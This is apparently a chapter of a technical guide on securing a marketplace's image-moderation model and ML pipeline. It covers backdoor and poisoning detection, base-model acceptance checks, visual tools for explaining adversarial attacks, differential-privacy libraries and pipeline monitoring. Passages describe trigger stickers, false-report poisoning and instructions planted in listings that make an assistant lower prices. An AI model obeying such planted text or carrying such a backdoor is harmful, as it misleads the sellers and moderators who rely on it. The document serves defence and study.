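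*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models. The test flags a model if its most unusual change exceeds anything seen in a separate group of clean models. It caught every backdoor in the paper, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with unusually small steps. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. With only six clean models tested, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 40%.

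The marketplace has a new fine-tuned model every month, so it could compare each one with earlier versions if it knew those were clean. This might reveal a backdoor planted through user reports, but not one in the downloaded base model, because every version starts from the same weights.

A defender who can't see a model's weights can examine its outputs instead. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a way to do this for models that locate objects in pictures. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need statistics about the model's training data and the raw predictions the model makes before the software discards overlapping ones. The marketplace's filter only assigns a category to each photo, so the team couldn't use this method without changing it.

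*BackdoorIDS* (2026) is closer to what the marketplace needs. It screens incoming pictures for systems built on a pretrained vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers for later layers to classify. In one test, the trigger worked in 89.51% of the pictures that BackdoorIDS caught but in only 48.98% of those it missed. If the same rate applied at the marketplace, about 49 of every 100 sticker photos it missed would activate the backdoor, so a seller who kept posting could still get some knives listed.

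These methods can give a team a reason to reject a model or look more closely at a photo, but they can't certify that a model is clean. Researchers generally test them on backdoors they planted themselves, and a real attacker may use a different kind. If a small team can't meet a detector's requirements, choosing a publisher with a known identity and documented training data may help more than running the detector.

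### Accepting a base model

The marketplace can turn these checks into a six-step procedure. One named person should carry it out before a new base model reaches the training server.

1. **Source.** Confirm the publisher's exact account name, since attackers use names that resemble well-known ones. Look for a signed commit, which shows who uploaded the file, and for a description of the training data. Reject the model if nobody can establish who made it.
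2. **Format.** Download only the safetensors version if there is one, and take the architecture code from a maintained library. If the publisher offers only pickle, look for another model before making an exception.
3. **Scan.** Read the result from each scanner as well as the overall label. Treat a missing badge, an unfinished scan or an unsupported format as "not scanned". If a scanner raises a warning, find out what the suspicious function would do.
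4. **Isolated loading.** Load the file on a separate machine or in a container that has no internet connection, passwords or customer data. Use current library versions and keep restricted mode on. Log any attempt to start a program or contact another machine. If a pickle file passes, save its weights as safetensors and copy only the new file to the training server.
5. **Behaviour tests.** Fine-tune the model on the marketplace's photos, away from the live site, and measure its accuracy. Then add stickers, logos and coloured patches to photos of banned goods and see whether the filter still blocks them.
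6. **Recorded version.** Record the repository, the exact version, the library versions and the file's checksum, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The monthly retraining should verify the checksum and stop if it has changed.

Suppose the filter blocks 188 of 200 weapon photos when they are plain, 185 when a grey patch covers the corner, and only 11 when a yellow sticker of the same size does. The grey patch barely changes the result, so covering the corner doesn't explain the drop, and the team should suspect a backdoor and reject the model. If all the stickers give results close to 188, the team has ruled out only the triggers it tried.

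A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the team accepted, but not that the file is safe. If someone later reports a problem with that model or library, the team can use the recorded checksum to tell within minutes whether its copy is affected.

The marketplace loaded its current base model long before it had this procedure, so the team should put that file through the same steps. If the file contains malicious code, the team would have to treat the training server as compromised, rebuild it and replace every password and key it held. If the team finds a backdoor in the weights instead, the server may be fine, but the filter needs a new base model, because more fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor.

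## Explaining attacks to developers and measuring what they learn

A marketplace developer could report the filter's robust accuracy of 3.7% and still believe that a seller has to break into a server to fool it. Explanatory displays are meant to correct such beliefs by letting people watch an attack happen.

Along with a test score, a display can show details such as which photos failed and how much each had to change before the model got it wrong. A curve for one knife photo might show its weapon score falling from 0.94 to 0.90 after a change of two brightness steps, and to 0.31 after four. Some displays trace a wrong answer to the parts of the network that responded differently to the altered photo. Others trace it to training records, which could help the marketplace's moderators find the accounts that filed false reports.

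### ADVEx, a display for learners

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents ADVEx, a web application that teaches evasion attacks to people who know some machine learning but little about attacks. The researchers first interviewed three people who had studied the subject and three who had taught it. None of the six had used a visual tool for attacks. One teacher said that people can see the difference between an original picture and an altered one, but not why the model gets the altered one wrong. Another wanted learners to see the effect on a whole dataset as well as on single pictures. Several said that working through the mathematics in research papers was daunting.

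You et al. drew five design goals from the interviews and earlier research. The tool should show an attack at several levels of detail, work with different attacks and models, and show two models side by side. It should also let learners vary the attack's strength and guide them through the attack step by step.

In ADVEx, the learner uses a slider to set how much the attack may change each picture, then launches the attack with a button. Bar charts show each model's accuracy before and after the attack. Two scatterplots, one per model, show each picture as a circle and place pictures that the model treats as similar close together. The left half of each circle shows the colour of the picture's true category and the right half shows the colour of the model's answer, so misclassified pictures have two colours. The circles move as the attack changes how the model represents each picture.

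Clicking on a circle shows the original picture, the added noise and the altered picture, along with the model's confidence in every category before and after the attack. An animation then shows how the attack computed the noise.

The scatterplots reduce a long list of numbers for each picture to two dimensions, so the distance a circle moves is only a rough guide to what changed in the model. ADVEx can show at most 12 categories, because people can't reliably tell more colours apart. The marketplace would therefore have to load only weapons and the categories most easily confused with them.

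### The study with 12 learners

You et al. tested ADVEx with 12 people at a university who had some experience with machine learning but almost none with attacks. Each person first took a nine-question quiz, with four questions on basic machine learning and five on material ADVEx teaches. After a five-minute tutorial, they had up to 30 minutes to explore the tool and used about 16 on average. They then took a second quiz, which repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones about attacks.

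The researchers excluded two people who scored below 50% on the basic questions. The other ten improved from 50% to 93% on the material ADVEx teaches, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00011), while their scores on the basic questions barely changed. All 12 participants agreed they had learned about attacks, and 11 found the tool engaging. The twelfth, a programmer, wanted to write code directly.

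Participants clearly knew more at the end of the hour, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the display. You et al. considered earlier tools too limited or too different for a fair comparison, and they designed ADVEx to supplement ordinary teaching. ADVEx includes a written tutorial and background text, so some participants may have learned the answers by reading. Participants had also seen a third of the attack questions before, knew that a second quiz was coming, and could win $10 for a top score. The study did not test them again weeks later.

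You and colleagues also suggest that ADVEx helps people without basic knowledge of machine learning, because the average gain remained large when they included the two excluded participants. The published averages imply that those two together answered 6 of 10 attack questions correctly (60%) before using ADVEx and 22 of 30 (73%) afterwards. That is a much smaller gain than the others made, and two people are too few to show whether the claim is true.

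The choice of attack also affects what people learn. The learners studied only the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that needs the model's weights. Someone could master it and wrongly conclude that every attacker needs the weights, or that every attack makes changes too small to see. The marketplace's knife seller had no access to the weights and made a visible change by cropping the photo.

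Seven experts then tried ADVEx with a second attack, which estimates the gradient from confidence scores alone. Two of them appear to have taken part in the design interviews. All seven thought the tool would help learners, and one noted that the confidence chart shows how the second attack changes a picture just enough to change the model's answer. The experts found it hard to tell pictures the model got wrong because of the attack from those it got wrong anyway. At the marketplace, it would be hard to tell the 903 photos that the filter misclassified because of the repaired attack from the 60 it misclassified without any attack.

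### Tracing poisoning to training records

ADVEx covers only evasion. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that shows how poisoning, the insertion of false training records, changes a model. The tool simulates two published attacks on every record in the training set and finds the smallest number of false records an attacker would have to insert to change the model's answer on that record. A red bar marks the record if that number is less than 5% of the size of the training set.

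They tried it on a simple classifier trained on 400 handwritten sixes and eights. One of the attacks needed only 14 false records (3.5% of the training set) to succeed on even the most resistant digit, and the classifier's overall accuracy hardly changed.

A second case used a spam filter trained on 400 emails, 157 of them spam. The most damaging attack inserted 51 false emails and reduced the number of spam emails caught from 141 to 127, which lowered recall by about nine percentage points. Another attack lowered recall by seven points with 29 insertions. A defender who looked only at the most damaging attack would miss this smaller one.

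To find the records responsible for a changed answer, the tool removes one training record at a time and retrains the model:

*I*(*r*, *x*) = | *p*<sub>without *r*</sub>(*x*) − *p*(*x*) |

*p*(*x*) is the probability the poisoned model assigns to a category for input *x*, and *p*<sub>without *r*</sub>(*x*) is the probability after retraining without record *r*. Suppose the marketplace's poisoned filter gives a knife photo a weapon score of 0.42, and retraining without one user report raises it to 0.47. That report's impact is 0.05. A moderator could then check what else the same account had reported.

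The method could easily miss coordinated reports. If 30 false reports make the same point, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. Two training runs of a neural network on identical data can also give slightly different scores, so the team would have to check that 0.05 is larger than this variation.

Computing the attack costs for 400 records took about 15 minutes. At that rate, the marketplace's 200,000 photos would take more than five days, and retraining a large image model takes far longer than retraining the simple one in the study. Ma and colleagues suggest analysing a sample of records first.

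The researchers demonstrated the tool to four specialists, one of them their own collaborator, in a group session of about 90 minutes. The specialists liked seeing the risk to individual records, and one suggested using the display to make the attacks more efficient. During the first hour, however, the researchers often had to repeat what the views and symbols meant. A marketplace developer with only an afternoon to learn the tool would probably struggle more.

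### Tracing a wrong answer through the network

AEVis is a tool for finding where inside a network an altered picture goes wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, designed it with two members of a team that had won a competition on attacking image classifiers. It looks for the smallest set of neurons that would give nearly the same answer as the whole network, by minimizing this quantity:

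( *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*; *S*) )² + λ|*S*|²

*S* is the chosen set of neurons, and |*S*| is its size. *p*(*x*) is the network's normal prediction for picture *x*, and *p*(*x*; *S*) is its prediction using only those neurons. The first term penalizes a changed prediction, the second penalizes a large set, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. An exact search would take far too long, so AEVis works on one layer at a time, groups neurons that detect the same feature, and uses gradients to estimate how much each group matters.

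In a photo of a sheepdog with a ball, AEVis found neurons that detect the dog's ears, its head and the white stripe between its eyes. It left out neurons that detect balls, which have little to do with recognizing the dog. A simpler method that picks the neurons with the strongest response would have included them, because they responded most strongly to this photo.

In one case, an expert used AEVis to investigate why a network mistook altered pictures of pandas for guenon monkeys. The network's responses to the normal and altered pictures were almost identical in the early layers but diverged sharply at one layer. At that layer, neurons that normally detect a black patch like a panda's ear did not respond to the altered pictures, and later layers failed to detect the panda's face. Other neurons detected a monkey's face in the top right corner of one altered picture, where a dark stripe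 ran between two bright ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the expert found it by searching for differences among a very large number of neurons, and such a search may nearly always produce some plausible explanation. The case study did not include the stronger test of restoring the ear neurons' normal responses and checking whether the network recognized the panda again. In a second network, no single layer stood out, so the other expert had to choose one from experience. Both experts had helped design the tool.

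Das, Park and colleagues (2020) built *Massif*, which sorts neurons by whether an attack suppresses them, excites them or leaves them active. They planned to let users delete neurons and see the effect, and to measure how far participants could reduce an attack's success rate. The published paper has only a scenario with an invented user, not results from participants.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, study only the last layer that detects image features. They found that one network used separate neurons to detect plane wheels and car wheels. An attack on an image of a plane silenced the plane-wheel neuron and excited the car-wheel neuron, so the network classified the plane as a car. An outside expert who saw this suggested retraining the network with the wheels hidden so that it would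 learn other features.

### Displays for newer systems

These tools are older, and their code may no longer run with current software. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing robust image models, has some similar displays. It can highlight the parts of a picture that influence a model and map where the model's answer changes. One axis of the map follows the direction of an attack and the other a random direction, so a developer can see whether the model fails much sooner under attack than under random noise.

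*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display for finding jailbreak prompts in large collections of conversations with language models. The display compares prompts with reported jailbreaks by meaning and by shared words. Analysts can also follow a whole conversation, which helps when an attack develops over several messages.

In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look inside the model instead. At each layer, they train a small classifier to recognize harmful content from the model's internal numbers. The display shows how this signal changes from layer to layer and which neurons contribute to it. Users can switch off suspected neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changes, a check that was missing from the panda case. Zhang and colleagues also report a fine-tuning experiment that supported the insights experts had gained from the display.

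The marketplace rents its language model and can't see the neurons, so its team couldn't use NeuroBreak. A display based on conversation logs would be more practical, but the team is more worried about instructions planted in listings than about users' own prompts, so the display would need to show which listings the assistant had read before each tool call. A developer could then see that the assistant lowered a price right after reading a rival's listing.

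### Who tested the displays

| Study | Who used the tool | What they used it on | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 12 learners, then seven experts | Image classifiers for ten categories of small pictures | Quiz scores, ratings and comments |
| Ma and colleagues | Four experts, including a collaborator | Simple classifiers trained on 400 records | Comments |
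| Liu and colleagues | Two experts who had helped design it | Two image networks and 1,000 pictures | Case studies |
| Das and colleagues | An invented user | One image network | A usage scenario |
| Li and colleagues | Two outside experts, guided through prepared cases | Networks for small pictures and for scenes | Comments |

Only the first study measured knowledge, and none of the five measured whether anyone made better decisions about a system in use. Experts' comments can reveal confusing displays and missing features. But experts already know how attacks work, so their approval is weak evidence that a display would correct a beginner's beliefs.

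Research on other explanatory displays shows that comparative studies are feasible. *NeuroViz* (2026) compares its display for teaching how neural networks learn with six other tools on usability, mental workload and perceived trust. A study of attack displays could make a similar comparison but would need different measures, because greater trust in a weak model would be a bad result. Adding more controls may not help. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people used explanations of an image model that identified birds. Interactive explanations gave them more control but also caused new difficulties, so the researchers recommend carefully chosen default views and limits on what the display can show.

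### A study of decisions

A better study would recruit working developers and randomly assign them to two groups. One would use the display, and the other would spend the same time reading a guide with the same facts. If both groups improved equally, the facts would explain the improvement, and the display might not be worth building.

1. Each developer draws a system they work on and marks where an attacker could do harm. The interviewer doesn't name any attacks, as that would give away some of the answers.
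2. The developer answers ten true-or-false questions based on known misconceptions, such as whether evasion requires access to the company's servers, and rates how sure they are of each answer from 50% to 100%.
3. The developer spends 45 minutes with the display or the guide.
4. The developer draws the same system again from a blank page, marks it, and answers ten new questions of similar difficulty. Half of each group gets the two sets of questions in reverse order, in case one set is easier.
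5. The developer reads test reports for six invented systems and decides whether to release each one.
6. Three months later, the researchers check whether the developer's real system has changed, for example through a new query limit or better logs.

Two security specialists score the drawings without knowing which group they came from or whether the developer made them before or after the session. They first list the realistic attack routes for each system. A developer who marks three of eight routes before the session and six after it has improved. The specialists also count marks where no attack is possible, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by marking every arrow.

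The specialists should agree beforehand that release is reasonable in three of the six cases and unreasonable in the other three. One unsafe case could show 65.8% robust accuracy, measured with an attack that never reached its permitted limit. One safe case could show only 3.7% against an attacker with the weights, but also give evidence that the weights are private, that realistic attacks through the API mostly fail and that a failure would do little harm. A display of dramatic failures might frighten developers into blocking every release. They would get the unsafe cases right and the safe ones wrong, so the study should report wrongly blocked and wrongly approved releases separately.

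### Measuring false confidence

A developer's knowledge and false confidence can both rise during a session. Suppose a developer gets four of the ten questions right beforehand, with an average confidence of 60%, and is at least 90% sure of only one wrong answer. Afterwards, the developer gets seven right but is 95% sure of every answer. The number of confident mistakes has risen from one to three, and the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers has widened from 20 percentage points to 25.

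Confident mistakes matter because a developer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague or run another test. Like the cryptographic libraries, displays of attacks can give people false confidence. You et al. point out that an earlier teaching tool used black-and-white digits, on which the added noise is easy to see, so learners could wrongly conclude that they would always notice an altered picture.

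### How many developers the study needs

The researchers should choose one main measure in advance. If they tested 12 misconceptions separately at the usual 5% threshold, a useless display would have a 46% chance of appearing to correct at least one, assuming the tests were independent. They could instead measure whether a developer gets at least five of the six release decisions right. Someone guessing would do this about 11% of the time.

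Suppose 40% of the developers who read the guide would pass, and 70% of those who use the display. The number needed in each group is:

*n* = [ 1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) ]² / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.4, *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.7, and *p̄* is their average, 0.55. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the display had no effect, the study would wrongly report one about 5% of the time. The factor 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is (1.379 + 0.563)² / 0.09, or about 42 developers in each group.

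The total of 84 is four times the number of practitioners that Mink and colleagues interviewed. If a fifth of the participants might drop out, the researchers should start with 53 in each group. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and would require about 49 in each group to finish. Asking each developer more questions doesn't reduce the number of participants needed, because answers from the same person are not independent.

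Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. If the display raised the pass rate from 40% to only 55%, the study would need about 173 developers in each group. A team that can recruit only ten per group can still watch where people get stuck and fix those parts of the display. But it would detect even the rise from 40% to 70% only about a quarter of the time, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the display doesn't work.

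## Putting checks and defences into everyday development

Developers who understand an attack still need a defence, and few will write one from scratch. Several libraries include ready-made tools for differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one record. Researchers have watched people use two of these libraries.

### Two privacy libraries and a missing bound

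Suppose an analyst wants to publish the average income of 1,000 people. The noise has to hide the largest change any one person could make to the average. If incomes can range from 0 to 200,000, one person can shift the average by at most 200, so the noise has to be on roughly that scale.

The analyst therefore has to give the library the lowest and highest possible incomes, known as bounds, without taking them from the data. Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Usable Differential Privacy*, use an example about ages to show why. A reported maximum of 115 could reveal that the world's oldest living person is in the dataset, which would be sensitive if everyone in it had a particular disease.

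OpenDP, a community project led by Harvard University, stops with an error if the bounds on the data are missing. IBM's Diffprivlib, which imitates standard data-science libraries, takes the bounds from the data itself, prints a warning about the privacy leak and returns a result.

In *I inherently just trust that it works*, Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024) studied 17 people using these libraries, ten graduate students and seven software developers. In a 75-minute session, each participant drew how they thought such a library worked, read one library's documentation and used that library to calculate an average income. Those with time left then worked on a histogram of ages.

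| | OpenDP (8 people) | Diffprivlib (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Average time on the income task | 18.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Correct at the first attempt | 8 | 3 |

Diffprivlib's users finished sooner, but most of their code was wrong, and the six who had made a mistake realised it only after the researchers prompted them. Two of the five people who got the warning about bounds didn't notice it at first. Another participant thought the highest value in the data was "probably a pretty decent bound to set". The mistake is tempting because that value is a good bound for accuracy.

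OpenDP's strictness also caused problems. None of its users got past the income task, and two needed a lot of help with it. Many errors were about mismatched number types, and the messages rarely helped users connect the required change to a privacy problem. One participant said they would have given up.

The difference between 8 of 8 and 3 of 9 is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.009). But if the two people who needed a lot of help count as failures, OpenDP's score drops to 6 of 8 and p rises to about 0.15. The researchers, one of whom develops a differential-privacy library, recruited through OpenDP's mailing list. They assigned each participant a library that person hadn't used before, so the results describe first-time use. Developers with no particular interest in differential privacy might do worse with either library.

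### Why users trusted the libraries

Participants also calculated the average for two altered datasets, one with some incomes removed and the other with those incomes replaced by blanks. Diffprivlib has a function that skips blanks, but it calculated the noise from the number of rows, including blank ones.

If 500 of 1,000 rows are blank, each remaining person can shift the average twice as much as the function allows for, so the result gets only half the required noise. None of the nine Diffprivlib users noticed the problem until they ran the researchers' code, which plotted many results. Only two people opened the library's source code, and one of them found the cause. IBM may have since corrected the function.

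Some participants trusted the libraries because their code was open source, and others trusted OpenDP because Harvard supports it. One trusted a library more because its documentation linked to a research paper, though nobody in the study clicked on such a link. OpenDP's list of its own known weaknesses reassured two participants who were researchers. This is a better reason for trust because a developer can check whether any of the weaknesses matter for a project.

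A developer can't verify every library from first principles, so relying on its reputation is often sensible. But a good reputation doesn't show that the developer has used the library correctly, and the mistakes with bounds came from incorrect use. One OpenDP user tried to check the noise by running the code repeatedly. With real data, this would have weakened the privacy protection, because someone who sees many noisy results can average out the noise.

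### Suggested settings in PSI

PSI is a graphical tool that lets people publish private statistics by choosing from menus instead of writing code. Murtagh and colleagues tested it with 28 people over three rounds and improved it between rounds. In the final round, 20 people read a short introduction, chose privacy settings for an invented survey and carried out 11 tasks, such as adding a statistic or making one more accurate.

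Eleven of the 20 participants expressed confusion about the privacy budget, the limit on the total privacy loss from all published results. Those 11 still completed an average of 8.9 tasks without a critical error. Nine of the 20 entered bounds or similar details that would probably have made a statistic inaccurate, but such mistakes rarely endangered anyone's privacy.

In an earlier round, one participant had copied values from the raw data. The researchers added a bold warning beside the field where users enter the bounds, and nobody in the final round repeated the mistake. Diffprivlib printed its warning with the result, after the leak had already happened. The studies used different people, tasks and tools, so the position of the warning may not explain the difference, but a warning beside the input field is easy to add.

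Sixteen of the 20 people chose one of the three settings that PSI suggested. Most people's choices therefore depend on what the tool suggests, which strengthens the case for safe defaults. One person accidentally swapped the two privacy parameters, so Murtagh and colleagues added automatic checks for unsafe values. They had also moved the settings to a separate window, because users unhappy with the accuracy might be tempted to weaken the privacy.

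Four of the 20 failed a task in which they learned that the data was more sensitive than they had thought. They tried to protect it by changing the confidence level or the error estimates, neither of which sets the overall level of privacy.

### What epsilon limits

The main privacy setting is ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more privacy. It has nothing to do with the ε that limits changes to a photo in an evasion test. Differential privacy requires that

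Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

- *M* is the randomised calculation, which could be an average or the training of a whole model.
- *D* and *D*′ are any two datasets that differ in one record.
- *O* is any set of possible results.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. PSI suggested 0.00001 or less.

This formula limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker claims that a photo was in the training data whenever the result falls in *O*. The left side is the chance that the attacker identifies a photo that was there, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false alarm for one that wasn't. Ignoring δ, the share of members that the attacker identifies is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and 1% false alarms, this is 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%.

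| ε | Largest share of members identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | No limit, because the formula gives 2,981% |

When ε is above about 4.6, the formula gives a limit of more than 100%, which rules nothing out. Swapping *D* and *D*′ gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly better. A model trained with ε = 8 may still withstand the known attacks, but the team would have to test this because the guarantee no longer ensures it.

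Even with the limit at ε = 1, an attacker can still learn something about which photos were in the training set. Someone who tests 1,000 training photos and 1,000 others might flag 27 of the first group and 10 of the second, so nearly three quarters of the flags would be right. The attacker would still miss at least 973 of the 1,000 training photos.

Privacy losses also add up across calculations on the same data. Munilla Garrido, Near and colleagues (2021), in *Do I Get the Privacy I Need?*, explain that the total is the sum of the calculations' epsilons, and that some libraries track this total and block further queries once the budget runs out. If the marketplace trained a new filter with ε = 1 every month, a photo kept in the training set for five months would reach a total of 5. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but the team should still choose ε based on the whole time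 it expects to keep a photo. The guarantee also applies to a single record, so a seller with 20 photos in the training set gets less protection than any one photo does.

Munilla Garrido and colleagues compared five differential privacy libraries and found that they differed most in how much they help the analyst and how well they block side channels. Side channels are leaks that the mathematical definition of differential privacy doesn't cover, such as those caused by the way computers round numbers. The researchers advise developers to choose a library mainly on those two points.

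The marketplace has little reason to start with this defence, since membership inference is last on its list.

### Checks at three points in the pipeline

The marketplace's team has to decide when to run each check and who should act on the result, and build these decisions into its monthly routine, because a library can't do this for them. The team can check the data before training, the new filter before release, and the live system every day.

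| Point | Check | Owner | Threshold | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Share of a category's new labels that come from one account | Head of moderation | More than 2% | Keep that account's reports out of training until a moderator has read them |
| Data intake | Share of knife reports that call the item harmless | Head of moderation | More than 20%, when 10% is normal | Leave out the month's knife reports |
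| Data intake | Base model's checksum | Engineer who runs the training | Any change | Stop the training run |
| Before release | 100 photos of partly hidden weapons | Same engineer | Fewer than 85 blocked | Keep the previous filter live |
| Before release | Query-only attack on 100 weapon photos, with 100 queries each | Same engineer | More than 25 get through | Keep the previous filter live |
| Production | Near-identical photos from one account | Moderator on duty | Three blocked, then one accepted | Hold the listing until a moderator has looked at it |
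| Production | API queries from accounts that share a payment card | Security analyst | More than 500 a day | Suspend the keys and contact the customer |
| Production | Price changes by the assistant that no seller requested | Assistant's developer | One | Switch off the edit tool |

Each stage catches different attacks. False reports are easiest to deal with at intake, before the filter has learned from them. The tests before release may catch a bad training run, whatever caused it. If the seller starts evading the filter only after the release, neither stage will show any trace of it, so the team also needs production monitoring. But Mink and colleagues point out that monitoring often detects an attack only after it has done some harm.

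Each of the two checks on reports can catch attacks that the other misses. If five accounts each file 20 of the month's 300 reports about knives, and all 100 are false, each account supplies 6.7% of the labels, well over the 2% limit. An attacker who knows the limit could stay within it by spreading the same 100 reports over 17 accounts, with no more than six each. But if 10% of the 200 honest reports call the item harmless, the false ones raise the number of "harmless" labels to 120 of 300, or 40%, and the reports fail the second check.

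A threshold also needs a fixed minimum. If the only rule were that each new filter may block up to three fewer hidden weapons than the last one, monthly updates could reduce the number blocked by 36 in a year without ever failing the check. Requiring every filter to block at least 85 prevents that. The team can choose the minimum based on how many missed weapons the moderators could find by hand.

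In production, the threshold depends largely on staff time. Honest sellers also photograph an item again when the filter wrongly blocks it, so some alerts will be false alarms. If a rule requiring three blocked photos and one accepted one produces 30 alerts a day, and each takes two minutes to check, a moderator needs an hour to review them. If requiring only two blocked photos raised that to 150 alerts, the moderator would need five hours and would probably start closing alerts unread.

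If an alarm hasn't gone off, there may have been no attacks, or someone may have changed the log format and broken the check. To test the alarm, a colleague can repeat the knife seller's four uploads on a test copy once a month and see whether the moderator on duty gets an alert. The team should also treat a check that didn't run as a failed check, because otherwise letting it crash becomes the easiest way to release on time.

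### Why checks without an owner lapse

Mink and colleagues asked practitioners who should protect their models, and got many answers. One participant named the security programmers and another the IT staff. A third thought the web developers would handle such a problem, and a fourth would hold the company's owner responsible for a breach. Several of those who assigned the job to others did not ask whether those people knew anything about machine learning.

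Some participants did only what their company's rules required, while others did more. One removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right. A company can't rely on such voluntary work, because the protection disappears when the person changes jobs, and others may not know it existed.

Isolation between teams makes this worse. Some participants treated data from inside the company as safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it. At the marketplace, the engineers might assume that the moderators screen reports for false labels, while the moderators assume that the training program ignores odd ones. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they leave no defence against false reports sent through the report button. Naming an owner forces the two groups to find out who does what.

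Deadlines and accuracy goals put pressure on teams to relax their existing checks. Suppose the new filter blocks only 81 of the 100 hidden weapons on the evening before its release. If no one has the authority to delay the release, somebody will probably argue that 81 is close enough to the required 85, and by next month 81 will be the new standard. The team can prevent this by letting one named manager grant exceptions in writing, with a reason and an end date. That manager shouldn't be the engineer who wants to release the filter.

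A defence that reduces accuracy is at a further disadvantage because its harm is easier to see than its benefits. If adversarial training blocks 200 more honest photos a day, sellers will complain to the support staff, but nobody will report the knife listings it kept off the site. The owner therefore needs to count what the defence stops, for example by running the old filter in the background on the same uploads. Without that number, the company will tend to switch the defence off.

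Mink and colleagues recommend "champions", enthusiasts within a machine-learning team who raise security questions and talk to the security staff. They add that champions may lack the expertise to build defences, so companies also need specialists or a security colleague who understands some machine learning. But earlier research on ordinary software found that when a company relies on designated experts, other developers may stop feeling responsible for security. A small team could give each check to the person who already does the related work and ask the specialist only to review the thresholds.

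### Tools that stop changing

The checks before release also depend on other people's software. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined the public code repositories of 28 tools, including ART, Foolbox, Counterfit and AutoAttack. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived.

A tool counted as active if someone had changed its main branch of code in the previous 180 days. The active tools were ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. CleverHans, an older attack library, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), so stars don't reliably show whether anyone still works on a tool.

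Owotogbe and colleagues estimated a median of 40.63 months from a tool's first change to inactivity. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts still-active tools for the time observed so far, and left out the archived tool. The estimated chance of remaining active was 92% after one year and 30% after five. The 40.63 months include the 180 days without a change, so the last change typically came a little under three years after the first.

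An inactive tool may still work well, because the rule measures only how recently someone changed the code, and a finished tool may need few changes. Six of the 22 inactive tools had changes in 2025, but none in the 180 days before the count. Even a spelling correction in that period would have made any of them active. Active projects can also be slow to respond. ART, which is active, took an average of 173 days to close a reported issue, compared with 149 for the inactive Foolbox.

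An inactive tool may stop running when the software around it changes, such as when a new version of PyTorch is released. The developer will notice that, but may not notice if the tool still runs and lacks recent attacks. Its results can then make a model look more robust than it is.

The tools also cover some needs much better than others. Thirteen of the 28, the largest group, focus on deep-learning models, and only three focus on large language models. Evasion makes up 89.1% of the supported attacks, a figure that apparently counts each attack rather than each tool. A team that wants to test for poisoning, second on the marketplace's list, has far fewer options. The search covered only Python projects on GitHub, and at most the first ten results for each search term, so it missed some tools. Neither garak nor PyRIT is among the 28.

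### Choosing a tool and recording its version

These findings suggest a procedure that takes the marketplace's developer a day or two.

1. **Start from the ranked list.** Write down the attack, the type of model and the framework, such as evasion of an image classifier in PyTorch. Drop every tool that doesn't cover all three.
2. **Check the repository.** Note whether the owner has archived it, when the code last changed and how many people contribute. Treat a long silence as a reason to test the tool more carefully. Look for a statement from the maintainers, since "finished" and "abandoned" look the same in the dates.
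3. **Run it on known cases.** Install the tool in a separate environment with the library versions that the team already uses. Attack a deliberately weak model, where the attack should succeed, and then a public model with a published result. If the tool can't reproduce the result, find out why before using it on the filter.
4. **Record everything that could change the result.** Owotogbe and colleagues recommend noting the repository, the exact release or commit (a saved state of the code), its maintenance status and the date of that status. They also list the supported framework versions and the other software installed. Add the attack's settings, the filter's version and the set of test photos.
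5. **Keep a working copy.** Save the whole environment, so that the team can repeat the test if the repository disappears or a new version behaves differently.
6. **Set a date for review.** Look at the choice again after a year, or earlier if the team changes its framework, someone reports a security flaw in the tool, or a new attack matters to the marketplace.

The record pays off when a result changes unexpectedly. Suppose the query-only attack got 22 of 100 weapon photos past the filter in March and only 9 in April. The filter seems to have improved, but the engineer also updated the attack library between the two tests. With both versions on file, the engineer can run all four combinations:

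| | March version of the library | April version of the library |
|---|---|---|
| March filter | 22 get through | 10 get through |
| April filter | 21 get through | 9 get through |

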